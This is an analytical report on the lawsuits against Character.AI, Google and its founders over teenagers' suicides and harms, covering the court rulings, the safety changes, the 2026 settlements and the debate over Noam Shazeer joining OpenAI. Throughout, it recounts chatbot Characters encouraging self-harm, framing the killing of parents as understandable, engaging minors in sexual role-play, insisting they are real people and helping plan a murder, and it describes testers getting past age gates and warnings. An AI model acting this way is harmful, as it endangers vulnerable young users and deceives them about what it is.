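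The distinction is easier to apply to some features than to others. An age check happens before a chat begins, so a court can assess it without judging the chat's content. The same is true of a tool for reporting bad replies. Human mannerisms are harder to classify, because a Character's "uhm" is both a design feature and part of what it writes. If the case had gone to trial, Garcia's strongest product claims would probably have been those about missing safeguards. But she would still have had to show that the safeguards would have prevented Sewell's death, which would have required examining the conversations.

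### The case against Google

Google said it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI and had only invested in the company and sold it services. Conway allowed Garcia to pursue two theories of how Google could still be liable.

One argument for Google's liability was that it had supplied a component. Under Florida law, the maker of a component can be liable if the component is defective, or if the maker plays a substantial part in building it into a product and this makes the product defective. Conway said it would not be enough for Character.AI to have used ideas Google had published. But Garcia had alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google, that Google had contributed its own technology, and that the product could not have existed without Google's specialised chips.

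Her other theory, that Google had knowingly helped Character.AI do wrong, required proof that Google actually knew about the wrongdoing and substantially assisted it. Conway thought a jury could infer knowledge from Google's internal research on the dangers of LaMDA. As for assistance, Google argued that it had provided only ordinary business services. In 2023 the Supreme Court had ruled that Twitter did not assist terrorists merely by letting them use a service that was open to everyone. Conway considered this case different because Garcia alleged that Google had adapted its cloud services to Character.AI's needs.

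Three months later, Shazeer disputed much of this under oath. In the declaration, which Garcia gave to the Senate, he said that Character.AI had built a new model from his published research, without using Google's private code or data. He also said that the company got the vast majority of its computing power from Microsoft and Oracle until March 2023, and signed its contract with Google that May after considering another supplier. If he is right, Google's chips were hardly essential to the model that Sewell first used in April 2023, although Sewell kept using the app for nine months after the contract began. Shazeer had an obvious interest in saying this, but his account is specific enough for company records to confirm or refute.

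Goldman doubted that Google's refusal to release the chatbot in 2021 proved what Google knew about Character.AI. The start-up might have fixed the problems, or Google might have believed that it had. Conway could not consider such evidence so early in the case. The objection is strong because knowing that a prototype is risky is different from knowing that another company's later product is defective.

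Goldman also feared that any company that lets others build on its model could become liable for whatever they make, but this seems exaggerated. Conway relied on allegations of an unusually close relationship, and the supplier of a component that is not itself defective is liable only if it played a substantial part in building that component into the finished product.

### The other claims

Garcia's negligence claim depended on whether the defendants owed Sewell a duty of care. She argued that the company owed him one because they had a special relationship, but Conway found no legal support for this argument, because a duty of that kind normally requires custody of the person, as when a hospital confines a patient. Conway accepted a broader argument that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control it. In the Tech Justice Law Project's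 *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), lawyers for Garcia called the decision "truly historic" and wrote of harms that all the defendants had a legal duty to prevent. Conway had decided only that Garcia's allegations, if true, would establish such a duty.

A related claim accused the defendants of negligence for breaking a Florida law that makes it a crime to simulate sexual activity live online for someone the offender should know is under 16. Neither side had properly explained whether written role-play counted, so Conway let the claim continue. Goldman questioned whether a text conversation could be simulated sex and whether the defendants had the state of mind the law requires. Both are serious problems that Conway did not resolve.

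The defendants objected to the failure-to-warn claim, arguing that Garcia had not shown that she monitored Sewell's use of technology or usually read warnings. Conway held that it was enough at this stage for Garcia to allege that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger.

The deceptive-practices claim rested on Characters that claimed to be real people or presented themselves as therapists. Conway noted that Garcia alleged Sewell believed the Characters were real, but not that he believed the therapist Characters held licences. She allowed the claim to proceed because of features that made Characters seem human. Goldman replied that a Character's claim to be real is part of the entertainment, not marketing.

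The evidence about Sewell's beliefs is mixed. He played under invented names, which suggests he understood at least some of the conversation as fiction. Yet he attributed feelings to the chatbot in his journal. He may have done both at once, a possibility the LaMDA researchers had warned about.

Garcia's unjust-enrichment claim concerned Sewell's subscription fees and personal data. Conway was not ready to find that access to the app was fair compensation for them. She also let the claim proceed against Google because Garcia alleged that Google had access to Sewell's data, but warned that "discovery may reveal such to be untrue". Goldman thought this was one of the weakest parts of the ruling. He argued that courts do not usually ask whether a customer got good value, and that nearly every business keeps customer data and uses it to win more business.

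### Why one claim failed

Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and did not allow Garcia to revise it. Conway gave two reasons, but reports of the decision usually mention only one of them. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Garcia had not properly alleged outrageous conduct, and MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025) quotes the same part of the order.

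The main problem was that Florida courts set a very high standard for outrageous conduct. Conway had previously held that meeting that standard typically requires offensive physical contact, and Sewell interacted with the Characters only through electronic devices. She added that the claim would fail even if the conduct had been outrageous, because it was directed at Sewell and not at Garcia, who was not present and did not know about the chats until after his death.

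Goldman, who reported both reasons, found the second puzzling because Garcia was also suing on behalf of her son's estate. Conway did not explain why the estate could not claim for distress that Sewell had suffered. The dismissal does not mean that she considered the chats acceptable, because the legal test excludes much behaviour that most people would find appalling, including sexually explicit remarks.

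### The two founders

Shazeer and De Freitas also argued that a Florida court had no power over them personally. Both lived in California, and Shazeer had sworn that he had never lived or done business in Florida. Garcia conceded that the ordinary rules did not give the court jurisdiction over them. She argued instead for piercing the corporate veil, which means ignoring the legal separation between a company and the people behind it. She said the company was their "alter ego" because they had controlled it so completely and misused it so badly.

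Conway found that some of Garcia's allegations "conceivably could support" the theory, but did not decide whether Garcia was right. She noted that the founders had not yet submitted evidence against it. She therefore denied their motions for the time being and gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence about the court's jurisdiction, after which the founders could renew their motions. The *Litigation Case Study* from the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group that supported the lawsuit, incorrectly states that the ruling "pierced the corporate veil".

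The order does not separately assess Shazeer's conduct. The founders had argued that Garcia did not allege they took part in any negligence. Conway answered in a footnote that the court's power over them, if any, would come from treating the company's acts as theirs. The survival of the claims against Shazeer is therefore poor evidence that he personally did anything wrong.

In August 2025, after giving Garcia's lawyers about 430 documents, Shazeer again asked to be dismissed from the case. His lawyers argued that the alter-ego rule applied only to companies based in Florida, and that Character.AI had always kept its board, accounts and payroll separate from his own affairs. Garcia's lawyers disputed both points. They also newly argued that the court could hear the claims against him without piercing the corporate veil, because he had personally directed the launch of a dangerous product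 into Florida for his own benefit.

In his motion, Shazeer's lawyers denied that he had started the company to avoid Google's safety rules. They also argued that even if he had, this would not have counted as misuse of a corporation under Florida law, and that negligence or recklessness would not have been enough either. They may well have been right about the law, but the argument concerned only whether a Florida court could hear the claims against him. He could have won it without showing that he had taken reasonable care to protect children.

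## Other families' lawsuits, limits for teenagers and the settlements

Five more families sued between December 2024 and September 2025, filing one case in Texas, two in Colorado and one in New York. The defendants in each case were Character Technologies, Shazeer, De Freitas, Google and Alphabet. The Social Media Victims Law Center, a Seattle law firm, represented all five families and Garcia. Meanwhile, Character.AI introduced a series of protections for teenagers and eventually stopped them from chatting freely with Characters. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle all four cases along with Garcia's.

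### The two Texas families

On 9 December 2024 two mothers, identified as A.F. and A.R., sued in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas. Their *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024) concerns A.F.'s 17-year-old son, J.F., and A.R.'s 11-year-old daughter, B.R.

J.F., who has autism, downloaded the app in about April 2023, when he was 15. His parents had set his phone to block apps that Apple rated above 12+, but this did not block Character.AI. A.F. alleges that within months he almost stopped talking, lost twenty pounds, had panic attacks and attacked her when she took his phone. She discovered the app that November, after he tried to persuade a younger sibling to download it.

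Her screenshots show one Character telling J.F. that it had harmed itself and that this had felt good for a moment. Others blamed his parents for his self-harm, and one talked him out of telling them about it. But another Character made him promise not to hurt himself again and suggested he call a hotline. His lawyers used this exchange to argue that the company had no consistent way of responding to self-harm, so the reply a child received depended on which Character he was talking to.

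The allegation that attracted most attention, made in a heading of the complaint, was that the app encouraged J.F. to murder his parents. The message compared his parents' limits on his screen time to abuse that might drive a child to kill. A.F. (2025), in *Testimony of A.F*, told a Senate subcommittee that the chatbots had presented killing J.F.'s parents as an understandable response. Telling an angry teenager this is dreadful, but it falls short of urging him to do it.

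The argument that the app caused J.F.'s decline depends heavily on timing. He had struggled at school a few years earlier, but A.F. says he was thriving at home until he started using Character.AI. In September 2025, almost two years after she found the app, he was living in a residential treatment centre. The chats may have done lasting damage, or something else may also have been wrong, and only medical evidence could show which.

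The complaint contains much less about B.R. She was nine when an older child showed her the app, and she presumably gave a false age to register. A.R. alleges that Characters exposed her to sexual conversations for almost two years, but quotes none of them. Because B.R. was under 13, the suit also included a claim that the company broke a federal law requiring companies to get parental consent before collecting a young child's data.

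The mothers' claims against Shazeer included negligence, failure to warn and deceptive practices. They brought their strict liability claim over the app's design only against Character.AI and Google. Their allegations about Shazeer's role largely repeated Garcia's and, like hers, included little about particular safety decisions. Shazeer and De Freitas did not respond to requests for comment, according to Michigan Public (2024), while Google said it was a separate company that took a cautious approach to releasing AI products.

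Much of the dispute that followed was about whether a court should hear the case. A.F. told the Senate that Character.AI had forced the family into arbitration, in which a private decision-maker replaces the judge and jury. She said the company relied on terms her son had supposedly accepted at 15, which limited its liability to $100, and then refused to take part once the family had begun arbitration. She also said it made her son testify under oath against his mental health team's advice. In October 2025 a magistrate judge allowed one child's claims to resume in court after an arbitrator found that the arbitration clause did not cover them, as the legal news service Mealey's reported in *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025).

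### Juliana Peralta and two other girls

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Thornton, Colorado, died by suicide on 8 November 2023, more than three months before Sewell Setzer. According to BOOM's *Character.AI Faces Lawsuits Linking Chatbots to Teen Harm*, she had downloaded the app in August 2023, about three months before her death. Her parents, Cynthia Montoya and Wil Peralta, did not sue until September 2025, in the US District Court for the District of Colorado.

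According to the lawsuit, as described in The Washington Post's *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025), Juliana was an honor-roll student who felt isolated when she began confiding in Hero, a Character based on a video game. *60 Minutes* reporters read more than 300 pages of these chats and reported in CBS News' *A mom thought her daughter was texting friends before her suicide* that she told Hero 55 times that she was feeling suicidal. Her parents allege that the company neither intervened nor directed her to sources of help. They also say that 10 to 20 Characters had sexually explicit conversations with her and that she started none of them.

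The count of 55 is some of the best evidence in any of the cases because journalists with no stake in the lawsuit read the messages themselves. Even a crude filter should have caught some of those messages. It is harder to know whether a hotline link or an alert would have saved her, which her parents would have had to address at trial.

The Social Media Victims Law Center also noted that Juliana and Sewell had both written "I will shift" in their journals, and inferred that each believed they could live in the world Character.AI had created. The shared phrase is a weaker link than it seems, because "shifting", the idea that people can enter a fictional world by concentrating on it, was popular among teenagers on social media before Character.AI existed.

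The law centre announced two other cases at the same time. One, in the Northern District of New York, concerned a 15-year-old called "Nina" in the court papers. Her mother alleges that Characters drew Nina into sexual role-play and manipulated her emotions. In December 2024 the mother read about Sewell's death and blocked the app, and Nina attempted suicide. She survived, and the law centre says she has recovered and no longer uses Character.AI.

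The other case, in Colorado, concerned "T.S.", a 13-year-old who needed a smartphone for a medical condition. Her parents had blocked internet access and vetted every app she requested, but in August 2025 they found she had been using Character.AI. They allege that its chatbots held obscene conversations with her and left her isolated and confused.

Shazeer was chief executive throughout J.F.'s and Juliana's reported use of the app, and for most of B.R.'s. His responsibility for what happened to Nina and T.S. is less clear, because at least some of their use may have come after he left in August 2024.

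In response to the new suits, a Character.AI spokesperson said the company invested "tremendous resources" in safety, according to The Star's *AI chatbots sexually abused children in the US* (2025). In IBTimes UK's *'You're Mine to Do Whatever I Want'*, Google replied that the two companies were "completely separate, unrelated" and that an outside body, the International Age Rating Coalition, set the age ratings in its app store. Google did not own Character.AI, but "unrelated" is an odd word for a company whose technology it had licensed and whose founders it employed.

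### Filters, warnings and a model for teenagers

Character.AI began adding protections before the Texas families sued. In October 2024, as Garcia filed her case, it introduced measures against talk of suicide and self-harm, including a pop-up message. By early November it had also reworded the notice on the chat screen to tell users that they were talking to an AI chatbot and should treat everything it wrote as fiction.

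The Texas complaint called these changes "illusory and ineffective". It cited Futurism's tests from late October, in which the suicide pop-up rarely appeared and reporters could ignore it when it did. When a tester asked about the new notice, the Character insisted it was a real person. On 29 November, the families' lawyers posed as a high-school student and talked to a Character called "Serial Killer", which told them to disregard the notice and then spent an hour helping to plan a murder.

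The lawyers' tests show that rewording the notice had not stopped Characters from contradicting it. They do not measure how often this happened to ordinary users, because the lawyers wanted the product to fail and chose a Character likely to misbehave.

In December 2024 Character.AI announced more extensive changes. The most important was a separate model for users under 18, which was supposed to give more cautious replies about sex and violence. The company also added one filter that checks what the user has written before the model responds, and another that checks the model's reply before the user sees it. The Texas families had asked the court to order such filters for self-harm.

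Users complained that Characters had become too restricted and had lost their personality, which is some evidence that the changes had an effect. But Character.AI still relied on the age users gave when they registered, so a child like B.R. who claimed to be older would have got the adult version instead of the teenage model.

ParentsTogether, a nonprofit that campaigns on family issues, ran the most substantial test of the new system. Two of its researchers, Shelby Knox and Amanda Kloer, spent 50 hours over six weeks talking to Characters while posing as children and teenagers. In September 2025 they reported more than 600 harmful exchanges, or about one every five minutes. In exchanges described by CBS News, a therapist Character told a supposed 13-year-old to stop taking antidepressants and explained how to hide this from her mother, and an "art teacher" proposed a secret romance to a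 supposed ten-year-old.

These results are alarming, though the rate is probably higher than most children would have encountered, because the researchers were looking for harm and used their own definition of it. Some of the failures may also have been in identifying children rather than in the teenage model. The service did not accept ten-year-olds, so the researcher playing one must have registered with a different age. This distinction hardly matters to a parent, since a child can avoid the protection by typing a false birthday.

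In December 2024, the company also made two smaller changes: it clarified its disclaimers and added a notification, shown after an hour of continuous use, that told people how long they had been on the app. The notification was meant to interrupt long sessions, but there is no good evidence of whether it shortened them. The clearer disclaimers had the same weakness as the earlier notice. J.F., Juliana and Sewell had all stopped using the app before either change.

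The Texas families argued that the October measures proved such protections had been easy to add. American courts generally refuse to treat later safety improvements as evidence of earlier negligence, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make improvements. Outside court, it is reasonable to ask why the company could introduce a suicide warning within days of a lawsuit but not in the two years before. That question is mainly for Shazeer, who ran the company for almost all of that time. The company was small for much of that period, but a warning triggered by talk of suicide is one of the simpler protections to build.

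### The federal inquiry and the end of open-ended chat

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and their effects on children and teenagers. It ordered seven companies to explain how they tested their chatbots for harm, limited children's use and made money from people's attention. The seven included Character.AI, which Shazeer had founded; Alphabet, the parent of Google, where he worked; and OpenAI, which he would join nine months later. The FTC used a power that lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so its order to OpenAI was not a finding that ChatGPT was as dangerous as Character.AI.

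On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for anyone under 18. *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* (Levine, 2026) reports that the company first limited teenagers to two hours of chat a day, then reduced the limit to zero by 25 November. They could still read their old conversations and use the app to make videos and images.

To enforce the ban, the company said it would estimate users' ages with its own software and outside services, and fall back on facial recognition or identity documents. This was its first serious attempt to stop relying on the age people entered. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Character.AI said the ban set a precedent for teenagers' safety and went further than its competitors had. The families' lawyers doubted how well the ban would work and worried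 about suddenly cutting off young people who had come to depend on the chatbots. Nina's suicide attempt, after her mother blocked the app, suggests that this danger was real, and a phase-out of less than four weeks may not have reduced it much.

For a broadcast in December, *60 Minutes* tested the ban shortly after it took effect. The reporters easily reached the adult version by lying about their age. When they wrote that they wanted to die, a link to mental health resources appeared, but they could close it and keep chatting for as long as they liked while still expressing distress.

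The first result is less damning than it looks because the reporters were adults, and software that estimates age from behavior might have classified them correctly. A fairer test would have measured how many real teenagers got through, but no such figure is public. Kentucky's attorney general alleged in January 2026 that the service still lacked meaningful age checks and effective filters, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The second result does not depend on the reporters' ages. A user could still dismiss the warning and continue, two years after 55 mentions of suicide in Juliana's chats had led to no intervention.

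When the company ended open-ended chat for teenagers, it gave up on making that chat safe for them with a more cautious model. It may have concluded that the filters did not work well enough, or that the lawsuits and the FTC had made young users too costly to keep. Shazeer's successors made this decision, so he deserves neither credit nor blame for it.

### What the defendants settled

On 6 January 2026, the two sides in the Texas case asked the court to pause it because they had reached a settlement that they said would probably resolve similar cases too, Mealey's reported in *Parties Seek Stay After Possible Settlement Of AI Chatbot Suit* (2026). A filing in Garcia's case the next day, quoted by the newspaper Dawn, described "a mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims between them". In mediation, a neutral person helps the two sides negotiate but cannot impose a result.

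The agreement covered five cases brought by six families: Garcia's in Florida, the joint Texas case, the Peralta and T.S. cases in Colorado, and Nina's in New York. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that Shazeer and De Freitas were parties to the settlement in Garcia's case, along with Character.AI and Google. Levine's account suggests that the Peralta case continued afterwards, but Law360's page tracking the case, *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* (2025), lists it with the January settlements.

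Judge Conway dismissed Garcia's suit on 7 January. She gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or show good reason to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. The deal was still pending in February, when an Orlando law firm claimed a share of the lawyers' fees and complained that nobody had told it about the settlement. Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* records that a former attorney called the firm's claims "baseless" and that a judge ordered it to produce supporting documents.

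The parties kept the settlement terms confidential, so the public does not know how much the families received, who paid, or whether the company promised any changes to its product. As Nolan reported, none of the defendants admitted liability in the filings.

About a week later, in a joint statement quoted by Legal Newsline, Character.AI and the families' lawyers praised the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on safety for teenagers. The same law firm had dismissed the company's earlier safeguards as illusory. The ban on teenagers' chats was a much bigger change, so the lawyers may have sincerely changed their minds. But the two sides had just agreed to settle and had good reasons to be polite about each other, so their statement is not independent evidence that the new protections worked.

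Both sides had the usual reasons to settle, whoever was right. Conway had refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims, and the defendants faced the cost of fighting five cases in four states, where jurors might read a dead child's last messages. The families faced years of appeals over free speech and arbitration, and would also have had to prove that the chatbots, not something else, caused each child's suffering. Because a settlement may not show who was right, federal rules of evidence generally bar either side from using one to prove or disprove a disputed claim.

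The settlements also left open the legal question that mattered most to other AI companies, which was whether they could be liable for a defective chatbot even if they hadn't been careless. JURIST quotes John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, who argued that such strict liability would discourage useful AI because courts see the injuries in front of them but not the benefits spread among everyone else. His warning is fair for AI in general but less persuasive for this product, because nobody had shown that sexual role-play with 13-year-olds had any benefits, and the company itself eventually decided to end teenagers' chats.

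The dismissal of Garcia's case ended the dispute over whether a Florida court could hear her claims against Shazeer. It also ended the chance that her lawyers would question him in front of a jury about which protections for children he had considered or rejected.

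## OpenAI hires Shazeer, and critics object, June 2026

On 17 June 2026, Shazeer announced that he was leaving Google for OpenAI. He and the other defendants had agreed to settle the family lawsuits five months earlier, but Kentucky's lawsuit, which also names him, was still pending. Most reporters covered the move as a victory for OpenAI in the competition for researchers. Maggie Harrison Dupré of Futurism wrote about the lawsuits instead, and most of the published criticism that followed repeated her criticisms.

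### The announcement

Shazeer broke the news in a post on X. He called leaving "a difficult decision", praised his colleagues at Google and said he looked forward to working with those at OpenAI. Just after 5 p.m. in California, The Information reported that OpenAI had told its staff that day. Some accounts give a date that is off by a day. The copy of the post in Neowin's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* (2026) is dated 18 June, probably because of time zones, and *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts* (Kahn, 2026) gives the day as Thursday.

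Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that evening. He called Shazeer "one of the people I have most wanted to work with" since the company's earliest days, joked that it had only taken ten years, and predicted that he would be worth the wait. *OpenAI Hires Google Gemini AI Guru* (Haranas, 2026) quotes the exchange and a statement from Google thanking Shazeer for his contributions. OpenAI dates from the end of 2015 and Shazeer started Character.AI in late 2021, so if Altman's account is right, he wanted to work with Shazeer years before Shazeer ran a companion-chatbot company.

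Shazeer had been back at Google for 22 months. The 2024 licensing deal had required him to return to work there, according to Quartz (2026), and Kahn presumed that any period he had agreed to stay was over. Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026) noted that it was unclear when he would leave.

Shazeer did not say publicly why he was leaving Google. Kahn considered money as a motive, since investors expected OpenAI to go public within months, but doubted that it would be decisive for someone who had probably already made hundreds of millions of dollars from the Character.AI deal. Kahn gave more attention to Google's caution. Before leaving Google the first time, Shazeer is thought to have written an anonymous memo, later leaked, that called the company bureaucratic, slow and too averse to risk. Current and former employees of Google DeepMind, the company's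 AI lab, told Kahn that these complaints were still valid.

Nobody has confirmed that Shazeer wrote the memo, so it is a guess that he left Google because of its caution. If he did, he left twice for much the same reason, which would interest anyone worried about his attitude to safety. But a researcher can be fed up with slow approvals and too many meetings without objecting to safety checks.

### A research job

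Shazeer's record as chief executive of Character.AI is more relevant to OpenAI if he has similar authority there. 9to5Google's *Gemini's co-lead is leaving Google to join OpenAI* pointed out that his post did not mention his new role. Altman's reply did not describe it either.

The available accounts of Shazeer's job are second- or third-hand. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI hires Google DeepMind researcher Noam Shazeer away from Google* (2026), a summary of The Information's reporting, states that he will work on new model architectures and further development of the transformer. eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal* gives his position as lead for AI architecture research and credits Dealroom, a company that collects data on start-ups. The State of AI, a blog, gives the same title and attributes it to Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, citing the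 business news site citybiz. Chen would know, but his original statement has not surfaced. The accounts are consistent, and none says Shazeer has authority over ChatGPT's features, age limits or release dates.

An architecture is the basic design of a neural network, including how it compares words, how much text it can take in at once, and which of its parts work on a given input. Both of Shazeer's famous 2017 papers were architecture research. Once a lab has settled on a design, it trains the model on text, teaches it how to respond to people, tests it, and builds a product around it. The families' main complaints, about sexual role-play, missing age checks and the lack of any response to talk of suicide, mostly concern those later stages, over which someone who only designs architectures would have little say.

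Shazeer's research is not completely separate from the product, though. At Character.AI, he had wanted to give the Characters a longer memory. An architecture that handled much longer conversations would help ChatGPT work through a large computer program or a pile of legal documents. It would also make ChatGPT a more convincing companion, which could increase the danger to users, but it might help protect them by detecting that someone had mentioned suicide many times over several weeks. Other people would decide how the product used his research.

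Job titles also understate the influence of famous researchers. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) observed that the most sought-after researchers bring judgement about which ideas to pursue and the ability to recruit other scientists. Someone hired for their judgement will probably be listened to on matters outside their job description, including whether a model is ready for release. Still, leading architecture research looks like a narrower job than Shazeer's last one, as a Google vice president who led the Gemini models with Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals.

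### Harrison Dupré's objections

Harrison Dupré published her article the day after the announcement. She began by writing that Character.AI had been "playing extremely fast and loose with safety and moderation". As evidence, she cited Garcia's lawsuit, the later ones, and the Characters that she and her colleagues had found on the site. The lawsuits are allegations, and Futurism's tests took place after Shazeer had left. Her description is still reasonable for his time in charge. Whether or not the families are right about why their children died, the service lacked basic protections. It had no suicide pop-up, for example, until October 2024.

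She argued that the site's "chaotic, free-for-all energy" reflected its founders' attitudes, particularly Shazeer's. As evidence, she cited his remark to No Priors about releasing a product and letting users decide what it was good for. She also pointed out that he and De Freitas were still running the company when Sewell Setzer died.

She gave too little support for this part of her argument. The remark does not show that Shazeer rejected any particular safeguard, and his comments to Sarah Wang about launching AI friends quickly would have been stronger evidence. His position as chief executive is better evidence than either interview, because he was responsible for the missing protections regardless of what he thought about users.

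Harrison Dupré also turned to OpenAI, which was already fighting more than a dozen lawsuits over consumer safety and wrongful deaths, some with allegations much like those against Character.AI. Eight state attorneys general filed their own lawsuits in October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

The allegations are similar, but Harrison Dupré did not explain what follows from that. She did not claim that Shazeer would make ChatGPT more dangerous or mention what his job would be. A reader could easily think that OpenAI had hired him to work on ChatGPT's personality or its relationships with users, but nothing reported about the job supports that.

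Her main complaint was that Shazeer kept being rewarded. He had made a lucrative return to Google only months after Sewell's death, and now the head of another leading lab was celebrating his arrival. She contrasted this with Garcia's opinion that the two founders "should not have the right to keep building products for people", which Garcia gave in early 2025 when Futurism asked her about their return to Google. Garcia may well feel the same about OpenAI, but no public comment from her on the June hire has come to light.

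The complaint about rewards depends on how much Shazeer was to blame and what consequence would have been fitting, not on his duties at OpenAI, because a research post can bring as much money and prestige as a product job. Garcia's answer, that he should stop building products for the public, is severe but clear. Harrison Dupré did not propose a consequence or call on OpenAI to withdraw the offer, restrict his work or explain itself, so it is hard to tell what would have satisfied her.

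She also treated the two companies' decisions as examples of the same thing, although OpenAI knew more when it made its decision. Google signed its deal in August 2024, two months before Garcia sued. OpenAI hired Shazeer after five family lawsuits, a federal judge's refusal to dismiss most of Garcia's claims, the parents' testimony to the Senate and a widely reported settlement, so it must have known about the allegations. Its decision is therefore better evidence than Google's original deal for the claim that such a history does little harm to a talented researcher's career. Google did, however, keep Shazeer in a senior position for 20 months after Garcia named him as a defendant.

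### How far the criticism spread

Of fifteen news sites, newsletters and blogs that reported the hire, only Futurism focused mainly on the lawsuits. The other fourteen treated the hire as a contest for talent, with headlines such as Axios' *Top AI researcher leaves Google for OpenAI* (2026) and The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint*. The fifteen do not include every outlet, and some of the fourteen may have mentioned the lawsuits in passing. Three of the more substantial articles, by Kahn in Fortune, by Haranas in the trade magazine CRN and by Axios on the week's departures, did not mention them.

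These stories mentioned Character.AI, usually as one entry in Shazeer's career history. Kahn called it a "viral chatbot startup", and Haranas described it as one of the hottest AI start-ups in the world. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, wrote that it had become known for letting people chat with AI versions of celebrities and fictional characters. These descriptions are accurate, but a reader who knew nothing else would have thought of Character.AI as a success for which Google had paid $2.7 billion.

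Haranas's article included only one outside opinion of the hire. An unnamed vice president at a firm that sells Google's cloud services called losing Shazeer and another Google executive "a bit of a sting." Google's shares fell more than 5% on the Monday after Shazeer and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate who was leaving for Anthropic, announced their departures. Kahn attributed the fall to the departures, though a single day's share price can have many causes.

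Kahn, at least, had room to mention the lawsuits, since his long column discussed Shazeer's earlier departure, his wealth and his possible motives. Journalists in general also knew about the lawsuits. Nine days before the announcement, The Next Web published *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026), which noted that Florida had sued OpenAI and that Character.AI had settled. The same site's report on the hire, *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI*, opened with the price Google had paid for him and the news that he was "switching sides".

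Kahn and Axios did mention allegations against another researcher, Barret Zoph, who had just left OpenAI for the second time. He was accused of misconduct when he left his previous employer, Thinking Machines, but denies that the company dismissed him for unethical conduct. The articles were about job changes, and they probably treated the two men differently because the allegations helped explain why Zoph changed jobs, while Shazeer had not lost a job over the lawsuits against Character.AI. If so, the reporters left the lawsuits out because the suits had affected his career so little, which was what Harrison Dupré had complained about.

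Her article also looks more widely picked up than it was. AInauten, a site that summarises AI news, published at least six versions of it under her headline, each with a short unsigned comment. A search for criticism of the hire will turn up all of them, but they contain no new reporting and give the views of only one critic and one commentator.

The comments fill some gaps in her argument. In one version, the commentator said the issue was how few consequences safety failures have for people regarded as technical geniuses, not whether a single researcher was responsible for every tragedy. In another, the complaint was that the industry keeps promoting its best builders after a crisis while responsibility for the harm stays unclear. In a third, the objection was that the industry was treating the hire largely as a technical upgrade.

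The commentator's most useful suggestion, in one of AInauten's versions, is that OpenAI give a frank account of what Shazeer learned from Character.AI, which product decisions he would now reverse, and how much power OpenAI's safety teams have when they conflict with the pressure to grow. An honest answer to the last question would be more useful than any statement of regret, because it would apply no matter whom the company hired. In the version that calls the hire a test of the industry, the commentator warns that OpenAI is gaining expertise in making chatbots more compelling. This is less convincing because, although Shazeer has that expertise, by all accounts OpenAI hired him for different expertise.

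Shazeer's announcement drew 136 comments in 21 hours from programmers on the forum Hacker News, according to frontpage, a site that displays the forum's posts. Most of the discussion was about his pay, Google's bureaucracy and the prospects for Gemini. A few people brought up the teenagers' deaths, and one wrote that anyone who builds relationship chatbots should be ashamed.

Harrison Dupré is the only critic known to have objected to the hire under her own name. The public argument was therefore small, and it provides very little evidence of what researchers inside OpenAI thought.

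### What can be said for the hire

Neither OpenAI nor Shazeer is known to have replied to the criticism. Harrison Dupré's article does not include a reply or say that she asked for one, and Altman posted his welcome before she published it. This report must therefore draw the case for the hire from anonymous commenters and from arguments a reasonable defender could make.

Such a defender might first point out that nobody has proved the families' claims. One Hacker News commenter went further, calling Garcia's case frivolous because no company should be held responsible for a chatbot that told a user to come home. Judge Conway did not consider the case frivolous, and it never rested on that message alone.

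The lack of proof is a good reason not to write that Shazeer caused a death, but it doesn't justify an employer ignoring the matter. A company choosing a senior leader can ask the candidate which protections he considered and why he launched without them, and ask people who worked for him the same questions, without waiting for a jury's verdict. OpenAI may have done all this, but it has not said so. Harrison Dupré's claim that the industry disagrees with Garcia assumes that OpenAI either didn't ask or didn't mind the answers, and nobody outside the company knows whether either is true.

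A different defence is that OpenAI hired a scientist, not someone to run a consumer app. A Hacker News commenter made roughly this argument, writing that Shazeer had helped invent the transformer and had not solved content moderation. Another replied that, given what Character.AI was, he should at least have tried. The second commenter was right about Shazeer's time there, because a chief executive is responsible for moderation even if his talents lie elsewhere. Even so, if Shazeer is a brilliant designer of models who was careless as head of a consumer company, it may make sense to give him research to lead and no products to run.

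This is the best defence of OpenAI, but it depends on facts that only OpenAI can supply. It would fail if Shazeer gained a say over how ChatGPT behaves with teenagers, and outsiders might not find out for some time. It also does not answer Harrison Dupré's complaint about rewards.

Responsibility for Character.AI was also widely shared. De Freitas was its president, an investor sat on its board, and other people ran it after August 2024. The AInauten commentator conceded, in a version otherwise hostile to the hire, that Shazeer's position did not automatically make him responsible for every interaction. That is a fair point about individual Characters and conversations, but a much weaker one about the missing suicide warning, because the chief executive ultimately makes decisions of that kind.

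Nobody seems to have argued that Shazeer learned from what happened, although this is the only defence that would make his record an advantage. Someone who has watched a popular chatbot go wrong might notice the early signs sooner than his colleagues. There is no public evidence that Shazeer has learned this lesson. His sworn declaration of August 2025 defended his motives for leaving Google, and his post about joining OpenAI did not mention Character.AI.

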